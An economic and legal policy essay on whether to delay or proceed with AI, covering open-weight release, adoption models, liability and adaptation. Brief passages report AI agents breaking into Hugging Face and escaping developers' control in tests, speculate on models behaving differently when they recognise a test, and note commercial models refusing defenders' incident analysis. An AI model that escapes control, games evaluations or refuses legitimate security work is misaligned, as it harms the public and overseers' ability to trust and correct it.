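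They limit the argument to harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone. They would not apply it to nuclear energy, whose dangers they consider more local and better understood, but they would severely restrict genetically modified organisms because these might spread. They ask whether a harm could spread, without estimating its probability. This test can identify technologies that deserve special attention, but a society may still have to choose between two technologies that could both cause ruin.

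The arithmetic is more useful for setting a limit. A society that wants a 90 per cent chance of getting through the next century without ruin has to keep its total risk to about 0.1 per cent a year on average. A risk of 1 per cent a year is far too high for that society, even though it would probably get through any single year without ruin.

### When waiting is irreversible too

The argument for waiting is weaker when waiting also causes irreversible losses. If a patient dies while a regulator examines a drug that could have helped, that death is as irreversible as one the drug causes. Sunstein writes that we often have to deal with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". In his environmental example, cutting the use of fossil fuels may increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries its own irreversible risks. Money spent on complying with a regulation also can't be recovered.

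People have used option value to argue both for and against cutting emissions early. The American judge Richard Posner argued that early cuts buy an option to slow global warming more cheaply later. Others have argued that governments should invest less in cutting emissions until they know more, because they can't recover the money. Sunstein thinks "wait and learn" makes sense only if people lose very little by delaying, and that the likely damage from climate change justifies the cost of acting. Here the supporters of precaution want governments to act at once. The option argument favours whichever policy keeps more choices open, which isn't always doing nothing.

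A ban meant to keep options open can also become difficult to reverse, for much the same reasons Collingridge gave for technologies. If a government prohibits a type of AI model, researchers may move to other fields and established firms may benefit from the lack of competition. The agency that enforces the ban will have staff and a budget to defend. As long as nobody uses the banned models, little evidence will accumulate that they would have been safe. A time limit helps because someone has to make the case for renewing the ban.

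The blog post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that waiting can miss a key window of opportunity as well as gradually reduce the benefits. For example, a vaccine that arrives after an epidemic saves few of the people it could have saved.

Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversibility, the loss of something unique. People who mourn the extinction of tigers don't think any amount of money would make up for it. He means that a single scale of value misrepresents such things, not that they are infinitely valuable. This is a good reason to look at what would be lost instead of only adding up totals, but it doesn't favour waiting in general, because the people who die during a delay are irreplaceable too.

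An asymmetry remains, though it is narrower than supporters of waiting sometimes suggest. The losses from a delay usually grow over time, and they stop growing when the delay ends. A society that has waited can normally still adopt the technology, but it can't go back after adopting it irreversibly.

Suppose a technology would save 50,000 lives a year but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people, an expected loss of 100,000 lives. If one year of research would reveal whether the danger is real, waiting is worthwhile, because a delay would lose about 50,000 lives and avoid an expected loss of 100,000. If the research takes three years, the delay would lose about 150,000 lives and is no longer worthwhile. If the disaster could kill a billion people, however, the expected loss is 10 million lives, and even decades of research would be justified if it gave a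 reliable answer.

So irreversibility supports waiting when the possible harm is much larger than the losses from delay, when people will learn something in the meantime, and when they can end the delay. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), an earlier article by Sunstein, gives another reason for extra care with catastrophes: people tend not to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.

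### Publishing the weights of an AI model

Releasing an AI model's weights is clearly irreversible. A company that withholds them can monitor how people use the model, cut off criminals and withdraw it if something goes wrong. It can also publish the weights later. But if other developers publish similar models, withholding the weights may mainly affect people who would have used the model for defence.

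Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this choice mathematically with three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as foreign governments, who can steal the withheld model or find a substitute; casual attackers, who mostly use whatever is easily available; and a large number of defenders. Withholding delays each group only until it gets an adequate substitute. In the baseline case, this takes sophisticated attackers about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, so withholding gives sophisticated attackers a head start.

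That alone doesn't show the company should publish. Publication also helps casual attackers, and Commey adds a one-time loss to both kinds of open release because nobody can recall the copies. He compares four policies by benefits minus harms, in the baseline case and across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Net benefit in the baseline case | Share of combinations in which it does best |
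|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Safeguards that experts can remove still help, because they deter some casual attackers. Giving defenders early access works only if they can protect themselves before attackers find a substitute. With the baseline figures, a typical defender has about a 72 per cent chance of doing so. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds only about 11 per cent of the time.

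The case for withholding gets weaker as attackers find substitutes faster. Controlled access does best in 25.3 per cent of the combinations where attackers are slowest and in 12.9 per cent of those where they are fastest. In a simpler version of the model, open release can be better above a threshold speed. But if casual misuse or the irreversible loss is severe enough, the company should withhold the weights however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

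In the extreme case, a hostile government already has an equally good model, so withholding the weights can stop casual attackers but not that government. Commey's formula favours publication with safeguards when the yearly gains to defenders and other users, minus the yearly harm from extra misuse, exceed the one-time loss multiplied by the discount rate (the rate at which the formula reduces the weight of future effects). With Commey's baseline loss of 0.38 and discount rate of 0.35, that threshold is 0.133 units a year. If the gains are 0.5 units a year and extra misuse does 0.3 units of harm, the difference is 0.2 and the formula favours publishing. If the harm is 0.4, the difference is 0.1 and the formula favours withholding.

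Defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves. In July 2026, after AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack code. The staff finished the analysis on their own computers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. Commey cautions that this is a single incident and that nobody ran a controlled comparison.

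Commey cites some evidence on how soon substitutes arrive. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. But some users may be unable to run a published model. The developer of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese open-weight model, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which a small hospital is unlikely to have.

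The model's percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions tested, not probabilities, and Commey chose the model's figures to illustrate the argument instead of estimating them from data. Controlled access did best in only 7.7 per cent of combinations when he narrowed the range of assumptions, and in 32.3 per cent when he widened it. The model also takes the severity of a catastrophe as an input, so it can't be used to settle a disagreement about how bad the worst outcomes would be.

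It also leaves out quasi-option value, because the company commits to a policy at the start and can't change course when it learns more. In practice, a company could offer controlled access for six months, study how people misuse the model, and then decide whether to publish. The chance to learn first is an additional reason to withhold, which Commey's results don't reflect. That reason is weaker if a rival will soon publish an equally capable model, because the company could then no longer prevent much of the harm it was studying.

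## Learning from use or learning before use

Two economic models of AI adoption lead to nearly opposite conclusions about waiting. They differ because in one, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, while in the other they learn only by using it.

### If time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will strike at an unknown date, and the sectors using the technology will suffer damage every year until they switch back. Some won't be able to. Secondary schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

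In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people grow more confident that no disaster will happen as long as none does, and they learn this equally fast whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed equal speed for simplicity, but they also think people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

In their numerical example, a sector should adopt the new technology when:

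N − O > μ × λ × η × [O ÷ (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1) × N ÷ (ρ − gₙ)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the yearly gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss from another year of exposure. It is the product of the chance that the technology is dangerous (μ), the yearly chance of disaster if it is (λ), the chance that the sector can't switch back (η), and the total loss to a sector that is stuck. That total, in brackets, is the old output the sector gives up plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output, where yearly damage is δ times that output. Dividing by the discount rate (ρ) minus a growth rate (gₒ or gₙ) converts a growing yearly amount into its present value.

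Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to account for lesser harms too. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, that half the sectors can't switch back to the old technology, and that the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 per cent, with a discount rate of 4 per cent.

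After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the faster-growing technology is dangerous has fallen to about 13.2 per cent. It produces about 1.2 times as much as the old technology, so a sector would gain about 0.20 of its old output each year by switching. The sector should switch if this gain exceeds the expected loss. The three factors before the bracket multiply to about 0.0033. If the damage would equal the new output, the bracket is 50 times the old output and the expected loss is about 0.16 of the old output, so the sector should adopt. If the damage would be double the new output, the bracket is about 649 times the old output and the expected loss is about 2.1 times the old output, so the sector should wait.

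Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is best to take about 40 years to reach full adoption of the slower technology, and almost 60 for the faster one. Their equations give these dates:

| Years until adoption by | Slower technology (2.6%) | Faster technology (3.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| The first sectors | 18 | 9 |
| Half of all sectors | 35 | 48 |
| All sectors | 43 | 59 |
| All sectors, with a 5% discount rate | 36 | 32 |

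A better technology can warrant slower adoption because the damage it could do grows with its abilities, and a sector that cannot stop using it suffers that damage indefinitely. At a 4 per cent discount rate, damage that grows by 3.8 per cent a year has a present value of 500 times its first year's amount, compared with 71 times if it grows by 2.6 per cent. The benefits grow too, but a short delay gives up only the first few years of them. If the damage would be smaller than the new output, faster growth instead justifies more adoption.

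The paradox disappears if the discount rate is 5 per cent instead of 4. As the last row of the table shows, full adoption of the faster technology should then take only 32 years, less than for the slower one. Caution also explains only part of the early delay, because the two technologies start out equally good and a sector that switched in the first year would gain almost nothing. The figure of 60 years is therefore an illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the right parameter values for AI.

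Their argument about companies is less sensitive to these numbers. If a company bore only half of the damage in a sector where the damage is double the output, it would adopt the faster technology after about nine years, although society would do better to wait about 37. A tax on each sector could correct this, but officials would need to know how much damage the technology could do in each one. Without that knowledge, they could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a set time and let companies in the other sectors decide when to adopt it.

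### If only use reveals the danger

The economist Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, objects that people can't learn about many of AI's harms by waiting. They would then lose the benefits of AI during a pause and learn little.

Gans's 2024 draft uses a two-period model. Suppose that full use of AI brings 1 unit of benefit per period and, if AI is harmful, also does 3 units of damage. People value the second period at 90 per cent of the first. The chance of discovering the harm during the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so 40 per cent adoption gives a 40 per cent chance and full adoption makes discovery certain.

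If people could learn nothing, they should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 33 per cent, because at that point the expected damage equals the benefit. If they can learn from use and withdraw AI afterwards, they should accept a higher chance. Writing b for the benefit, d for the damage and β for the weight on the second period, full adoption is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below:

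(1 + β)b ÷ (d + βb) = 1.9 ÷ 3.9, or about 49 per cent

(The draft prints a minus sign in place of the second plus, which would give 90 per cent, but the proof leads to the plus.) At a 40 per cent chance of harm, for example, people expect to lose 0.20 units in the first period. They then have a 60 per cent chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining another 0.90, worth 0.54 on average. The trial is therefore worth 0.34 overall, despite the expected loss in the first period.

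The advice changes if people can't withdraw AI. They should then adopt it fully only if the chance of harm is below about 21 per cent. Above that, it is better to adopt partially and expand if no harm appears. Where μ is the chance of harm, the best first step is:

½ + (b − μd) ÷ [2βμ(d − b)]

At a 30 per cent chance of harm, the payoff is highest with about 59 per cent adoption. The formula printed in the draft gives 77 per cent, but that does not maximise the payoff in the draft's own proof. Even at a 35 per cent chance of harm, when adoption would be a mistake without learning, it is worth starting with about 46 per cent adoption to find out whether AI is harmful. Above about a 37.5 per cent chance, people should not adopt AI at all.

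Gans summarises how each way of learning affects first-period adoption, compared with a world in which people can't learn. A planner is "optimistic" here if they would adopt AI even without learning more.

| | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn from use | Speed up | Slow down if optimistic; speed up if pessimistic |
| People learn in the laboratory | No change | Slow down if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

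The two models have more in common than their conclusions suggest. In both, an optimist who can't undo adoption has a reason to slow down. If every sector in Acemoglu and Lensman's model could switch back to the old technology, η and the right side of their rule would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more. The models differ mainly on whether the need to learn is itself a reason to use AI sooner.

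When use is irreversible, even mediocre tests can be better than learning from use. Gans's model gives the following values at a 30 per cent chance of harm.

| Policy when use is irreversible | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Wait, learn nothing, then adopt | 0.09 |
| Adopt fully at once | 0.19 |
| Adopt 59 per cent, then expand if no harm appears | 0.28 |
| Wait for tests that would reveal the harm half the time | 0.36 |
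| Wait for tests that would always reveal it | 0.63 |

Waiting beats partial adoption as long as the tests have more than about a 35 per cent chance of revealing the harm. Supporters of proceeding therefore have to show either that tests would miss the harm nearly two-thirds of the time or that people can undo adoption. If people can undo it, adopting fully at once is worth 0.73, which is more than any policy in the table.

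### How well the assumptions fit AI

Both models are risk-neutral, meaning that a possible loss counts only in proportion to its size and probability. This makes trials look attractive. In the trial worth 0.34, people had a 60 per cent chance of gaining 1.9 units and a 40 per cent chance of losing 2. If they care twice as much about losses as about gains, the trial is worth −0.46 to them and they should refuse it. Risk neutrality is hard to defend when the harm could ruin a society.

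Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that danger becomes less likely the longer none is found. That is reasonable for a danger that would appear whether or not people used the technology, such as a flaw that researchers are steadily looking for. If the danger would appear only in use, ten years without use are no evidence of safety. In the year-10 example, the chance of danger would still be 20 per cent and the expected loss would be 0.25 instead of 0.16, so even the sector with the least damage should keep waiting, although it would have learned nothing from the wait so far.

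The assumption is also a problem for learning from use. AI systems keep changing, so a year without observed harm from one model is only weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. Some harms may also appear only after people have stopped monitoring for them.

Gans assumes that full use always reveals the harm and that a planner can then withdraw AI completely. In the example with a 40 per cent chance of harm, the value of the trial falls from 0.34 to −0.02 if people notice the harm only half the time, or if they always notice it but manage to withdraw AI only half the time. Learning from use is therefore valuable only if somebody is watching for harm and somebody has the power to withdraw the technology, and no single planner has that power over AI. Gans acknowledges that countries can learn from each other's adoption, which gives each of them a reason to let others take the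 risk.

More use doesn't always mean more learning either, because people need something to compare with. Suppose every school adopts an AI tutor in the same year and exam results fall by 3 per cent. The tutor might have caused the fall, but so might a new exam or some other change that year. If only half the schools, chosen at random, had adopted it, officials could compare the two groups. Social media presents the same problem. Gans wrote in his commentary for Project Syndicate that many people now worry that it harms children's mental health, but it is so widespread that regulators have no simple remedy. Few children have grown up without it, so researchers have few to compare with those who use it.

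### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In practice, people learn in both ways at once. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. A company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and can't scale it back down. It learns both by scaling up and by waiting, and the two kinds of learning can depend on each other. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used a product for several years, so neither a long trial with a few users nor a short trial with many would reveal it.

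The company is also more willing than society to take risks, because it keeps a large share of the gains and bears only part of the harm. It may know more than the regulator, who can't check what it knows.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case result with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. A government might let an AI system make 1 per cent of hospital diagnoses in the first year, then raise the cap to 5 per cent if the results are good or keep it at 1 per cent if they are worrying.

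The proof relies on what the company reveals by going slower than the cap. A company that is more willing to take risks than society is will hold back only if it has seen something worrying. Society is then at least as well off as if the regulator had set the pace itself, even if the regulator never learns what the company saw. The company must be able to slow down without penalty, or it might carry on despite bad news.

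Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of all the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator will never have reason to abandon halfway. Under the others, a government might announce strict rules and then relax them once the technology became profitable.

The theorem doesn't determine how high the cap should be. To calculate it, the regulator needs its own estimates of the benefits, the harms and how fast people will learn, and people disagree about these. The regulator also has to observe how far a company has scaled up and be able to stop it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how it would do either.

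They are sceptical of stopping too early. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 letter calling for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from continued scaling. The following month, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Even if that had not happened, a few years without a disaster would be weak evidence about the risk of a rare one.

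### Somebody has to do the learning

Waiting produces knowledge only if someone does the research, so very little would be learned from a six-month pause in which companies did no safety research. In *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (2025), learning about harm is an investment that competes with innovation for a company's money, and regulators often act only after the product is on sale.

Companies also have mixed motives when they test. Lee argues in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* that a seller that must pay for harms nobody could have known about has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can drop or repair a bad product before the public finds out. It also has a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) adds that scientists and companies who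 disagree with the regulator have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly.

Limited public trials can ease some of these problems. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either approve a system for immediate release or require a supervised trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They favour this over a tax on expected harm because developers and regulators disagree about the danger and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. The procedure works only if a small trial can reveal the harm and contain it.

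A delay can also give researchers time to make a technology safer, as well as to find out how dangerous it is. The time they need depends on how productive their research is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works through a scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, in which a developer has to cut the monthly chance of catastrophe to about a fifty-seventh of what it would be without protection. If the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, this takes at least 17.2 months. If the research is half as productive, it takes about 34 months, longer than the 30 months the scenario allows for all of development. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, so nobody can say confidently how long a delay would have to be.

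### Which harms testing can reveal

Testing before release works best for dangerous abilities. To find out whether a model could help someone break into a hospital network or make a toxic chemical, experts can try to get it to do so, without needing a million users. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends using such tests to decide whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict a model's use or postpone its release. A successful attempt can justify holding a model back before anyone has been hurt, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

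A small trial will usually miss rare failures, so it used to seem that only wide use could reveal them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict some of these failures. The researchers estimated the probability that each request would produce the bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. The highest probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the number of requests grows, so the researchers could extend the trend beyond what they had tested. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests, for behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry or seeking power.

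This weakens the case for learning from use, because a developer could test a million requests and forecast what would happen with a billion. But the forecast covers only behaviour that someone thought to look for, and only for requests like those tested. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that people adapt to a system and find unintended uses for it. Microsoft discovered this in 2016, when users got its chatbot Tay to post racist messages and the company withdrew it within a day. A small public trial would probably have revealed that problem too.

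Harms that build up slowly in people are much harder to test for. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that only continuous monitoring in real use can detect growing dependence on AI, loss of skills, or the replacement of human company. Averages may hide these effects. Longer conversations might reflect healthy interest in adults but unhealthy attachment in teenagers, so monitoring has to separate age groups.

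Some harms don't exist until many people use a system. Cai (2026), in *The AI Skill Trap*, models an economy in which workers acquire skill by doing their jobs and AI learns from records of what workers have done. AI makes each worker more productive today but may slow the growth of their skill, and as more people rely on it, the data it learns from gets worse. In the version Cai fits to data, the economy divides into a highly skilled group and a low-skilled group that depends entirely on AI. A company could test its product on 1,000 workers for a month without finding any of this, because those workers would barely affect the data.

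Gans makes the same point more generally, arguing that a laboratory can reveal AI's direct effects but not how a whole society will adjust to them. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives as examples misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. Even wide use may not settle such questions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the effects on society are so diffuse that researchers struggle to describe them with much confidence.

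For these social harms, proceeding gradually seems better than waiting or adopting everywhere at once. Delaying all use would reveal little, and the harms usually develop slowly enough for people to respond. But they may also be hard to reverse, so it helps to keep some schools, firms and regions without the technology, both for comparison and to make it easier to go back. Developers and regulators also have to collect the evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes three sources: data on where companies have built a model into their products, data on how people use those products, and reports of incidents and other effects.

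The hardest danger to learn about is that a model has a dangerous ability and would use it against people's wishes. Tests can reveal the ability, but if the model can recognise a test, its behaviour there is a poor guide to what it would do in real use. Real use would be more informative, but if the model can do enough damage, the first clear evidence might be a disaster. Until better methods exist, developers can give such a model little access to outside systems and extend that access slowly, which protects people only if developers can still withdraw it.

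## What dealing with the consequences requires

Adapting afterwards works only if society can notice the harm, trace it to its cause, stop or change the technology (by withdrawing a model, for example), repair the damage and compensate the injured. Supporters of proceeding often mention courts, recalls and insurance, but each helps with only some of these tasks.

### Five tasks and how they fail

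Suppose 500 hospitals start using an AI model to set drug doses, and the model gets the dose slightly wrong for patients with kidney disease. Each hospital treats 2,000 such patients a year, of whom about 100 would have died anyway. If the wrong doses kill five more at each hospital, no single hospital is likely to notice, because the number of deaths often varies by ten or more by chance. Across all the hospitals, the wrong doses would kill 2,500 people a year on top of the usual 50,000. Chance could not explain an increase that large, but someone would have to pool the hospitals' records to see it.

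Investigators then have to connect the deaths to the model. The patients were already ill and taking other drugs, and the hospitals may have changed their procedures in the same year. If investigators blame one of the drugs, the model stays in use.

A developer that runs the model itself can easily stop the harm. But a hospital that runs its own copy might keep using the faulty version for years, and a hospital that has dismissed the pharmacists who used to set doses can't simply switch the model off.

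Deaths cannot be undone. Survivors with damaged kidneys may need dialysis, and hospitals may not have enough machines. Compensation may be hard to get because the hospital and the developer will probably blame each other, the developer will hold much of the evidence, and whoever loses in court may be unable to pay.

Failure at an early task usually blocks the later ones. If society had an 80 per cent chance of completing each task after completing the one before, it would have only a 33 per cent chance of completing all five. Delay also matters, because another 5,000 people would die if society noticed the error after three years instead of one.

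### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. It compensates victims, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful in the first place. The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine whether liability works better than safety rules set in advance:

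1. Who knows more about the danger. If companies understand the risks and precautions better than officials do, liability lets them choose the precautions themselves.
2. Whether the company could pay for all the harm.
3. Whether anyone would sue. Victims may not know who harmed them, for example, or the harm may appear only decades later.
4. Administrative costs. Courts deal only with cases in which someone claims harm, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies too.

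The first and fourth conditions often favour liability, while the second and third can favour regulation. The second is a serious problem when a small company has a dangerous product. Suppose an AI company has $50 million in assets and its model has a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $10 million would cut that chance to 1 per cent, preventing $40 million of expected damage, so society would benefit if the company bought it. But the company can't lose more than the $50 million it has, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected losses by only about $2 million.

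The company would need about $250 million in assets before the threat of a lawsuit made the safeguard worth buying, or $500 million if victims had only an even chance of suing successfully. A regulator could require the safeguard if it knew the safeguard existed and worked. It could also require the company to carry insurance, which would help if insurers could tell careful companies from careless ones.

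Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) concludes that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount. Regulators lack information, and companies that might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages have too little reason to take care. Using both is generally better than relying on one.

Shavell thought that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment needed direct restrictions as well as liability. His reasoning fits AI fairly well. Developers know their models best, which favours liability, but the worst accidents could do more damage than even the largest company could pay for. Thierer's reply that injured people can sue therefore holds only for harm that victims can trace to a company with enough money to compensate them.

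### Character.AI

Character.AI, whose users chat with artificial characters, is a recent test of liability. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families brought similar cases. According to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the company later added pop-ups pointing users to mental health resources and stopped people under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots.

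The company settled five cases in January 2026, including Garcia's. Its founders and Google, which had hired them, were also defendants in her case and joined the settlement, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that a buyer had bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of its intellectual property and for certain legal claims. A court still has to approve both deals at a hearing planned for 7 and 8 December.

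The lawsuits helped change the product, but the restriction on teenagers came about a year after Garcia sued and more than a year and a half after her son died. Because the parties settled, the cases ended without a verdict on whether the chatbots had caused the deaths, so other companies learned little about what the law required of them.

The defendants did not disclose how much compensation the five families would receive or how much of it Google would pay. When a company can't pay its victims, a wealthy co-defendant can, but only if the law allows the victims to recover money from it.

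Families with unsettled claims may be worse off. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, as far as the law allows. The buyer would then get the platform without its past liabilities, and people with claims against the old company would have to seek payment from whatever money the bankruptcy leaves. The early court papers that Bot Mutiny reviewed in *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) did not explain how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits.

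Suppose injured users had valid claims of $100 million, other creditors were owed $50 million, and $45 million was left to divide among them in proportion to their claims. Each would get 30 cents on the dollar.

According to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), the company said that legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy but that its business was unsustainable even without them. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the combined price of over $52 million would have covered only about six months of losses. A start-up can therefore run out of money before anyone has determined what it owes, whether or not its product was dangerous.

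### California sues OpenAI

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI to try to change the company's behaviour before a worse accident. The suit concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that interferes with rights the public shares. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

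The fines alone are unlikely to deter a company of OpenAI's size. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two would owe $400,000 in total. A different way of counting could produce a much larger sum, but the orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more.

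The complaint also shows how the first task can fail. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, outsiders could not learn from about two-thirds of the incidents, and anyone harmed in them might not have known whom to sue. Bonta's office had an advantage over ordinary victims because it could issue a subpoena.

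Nobody has yet proved these allegations in court. A judgment could take years, and by then OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Software security is a good place to study repair because people record both flaws and fixes. As part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. The security firm VulnCheck examined the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By early November Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings, of which the ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, the people who look after the software, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Fixes made up about 4 per cent of these two groups combined.

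In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 202 fixes and 2,096 flaws waiting with maintainers. Over about the next two months, the queue grew by 2,770 flaws, while the number of recorded fixes rose by 15. At that rate, maintainers would need more than 50 years to clear the queue even if no new reports arrived.

That figure is too bad to take literally, and incomplete records probably explain part of it. Anthropic had not updated the ledger from May until early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures, found some of the criticism justified but noted that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

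People can't check flaws as fast as AI finds them. In October, Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Maintainers then have to judge the reports themselves. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

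AI might eventually speed up repairs too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious and complicated software flaws. The models seldom produced a complete repair. They often blocked some routes of attack but left others open, and they sometimes changed how the program behaved. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and AI companies have since released stronger models. But someone would still have to test even a perfect repair and install it on every affected machine.

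Attackers never use most software flaws, so a backlog of flaws is not the same as damage. VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers exploited. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, a November article by the French technology site Clubic, reports VulnCheck's finding that the share of all flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

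The steady rate of exploitation is only partly reassuring, because the number of flaws is growing. By mid-November 2026, the year's recorded flaws had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025. At 1.4 per cent, that means about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. Attackers don't seem to have become more successful per flaw, but defenders have about twice as many exploited flaws to deal with.

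### The adaptation window

The adaptation window is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer". At first only a few well-funded organisations can use the capability, so everyone else has some time to prepare.

Falling prices shorten the window. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1,000 to use today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. The time until a given user can afford it is:

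years = ln(cost today ÷ cost the user can afford) ÷ ln(13)

Suppose a new kind of cyberattack needs $1 million of computing, and a typical criminal gang can spend $10,000. The gang will be able to afford it in about 1.8 years. If costs only halved each year, the gang would have to wait 6.6 years.

Epoch AI's estimate may not apply to every dangerous capability, and price isn't the only barrier. Developers can lengthen the window by training cheap models to refuse dangerous requests, though publishing a model's weights can shorten it again. Since the leading open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, the window for some capabilities may be much shorter than the price calculation suggests.

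Defenders also get cheaper AI, but faster AI doesn't speed up all of their work. If hospitals start replacing vulnerable equipment when a new AI capability appears and need three years to finish, criminals who get the capability after 1.8 years can attack them for 1.2 years before they finish. To avoid this, hospitals have to start before the capability appears, or somebody has to keep it from criminals for longer. Adapting may therefore require a delay, which supporters of proceeding should be willing to accept if defenders use the time well.

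The time to prepare also starts later for the public than for the developer. If a company discovers a dangerous capability and tells nobody for six months, defenders lose six months of preparation.

### How much can society prepare for?

The best-known recent case for relying on adaptation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt inventions much more slowly than researchers produce them. They adopt Wildavsky's idea of resilience but emphasise preparation. They argue that governments should hire technical experts, require companies to report incidents, protect whistle-blowers and help defenders use AI.

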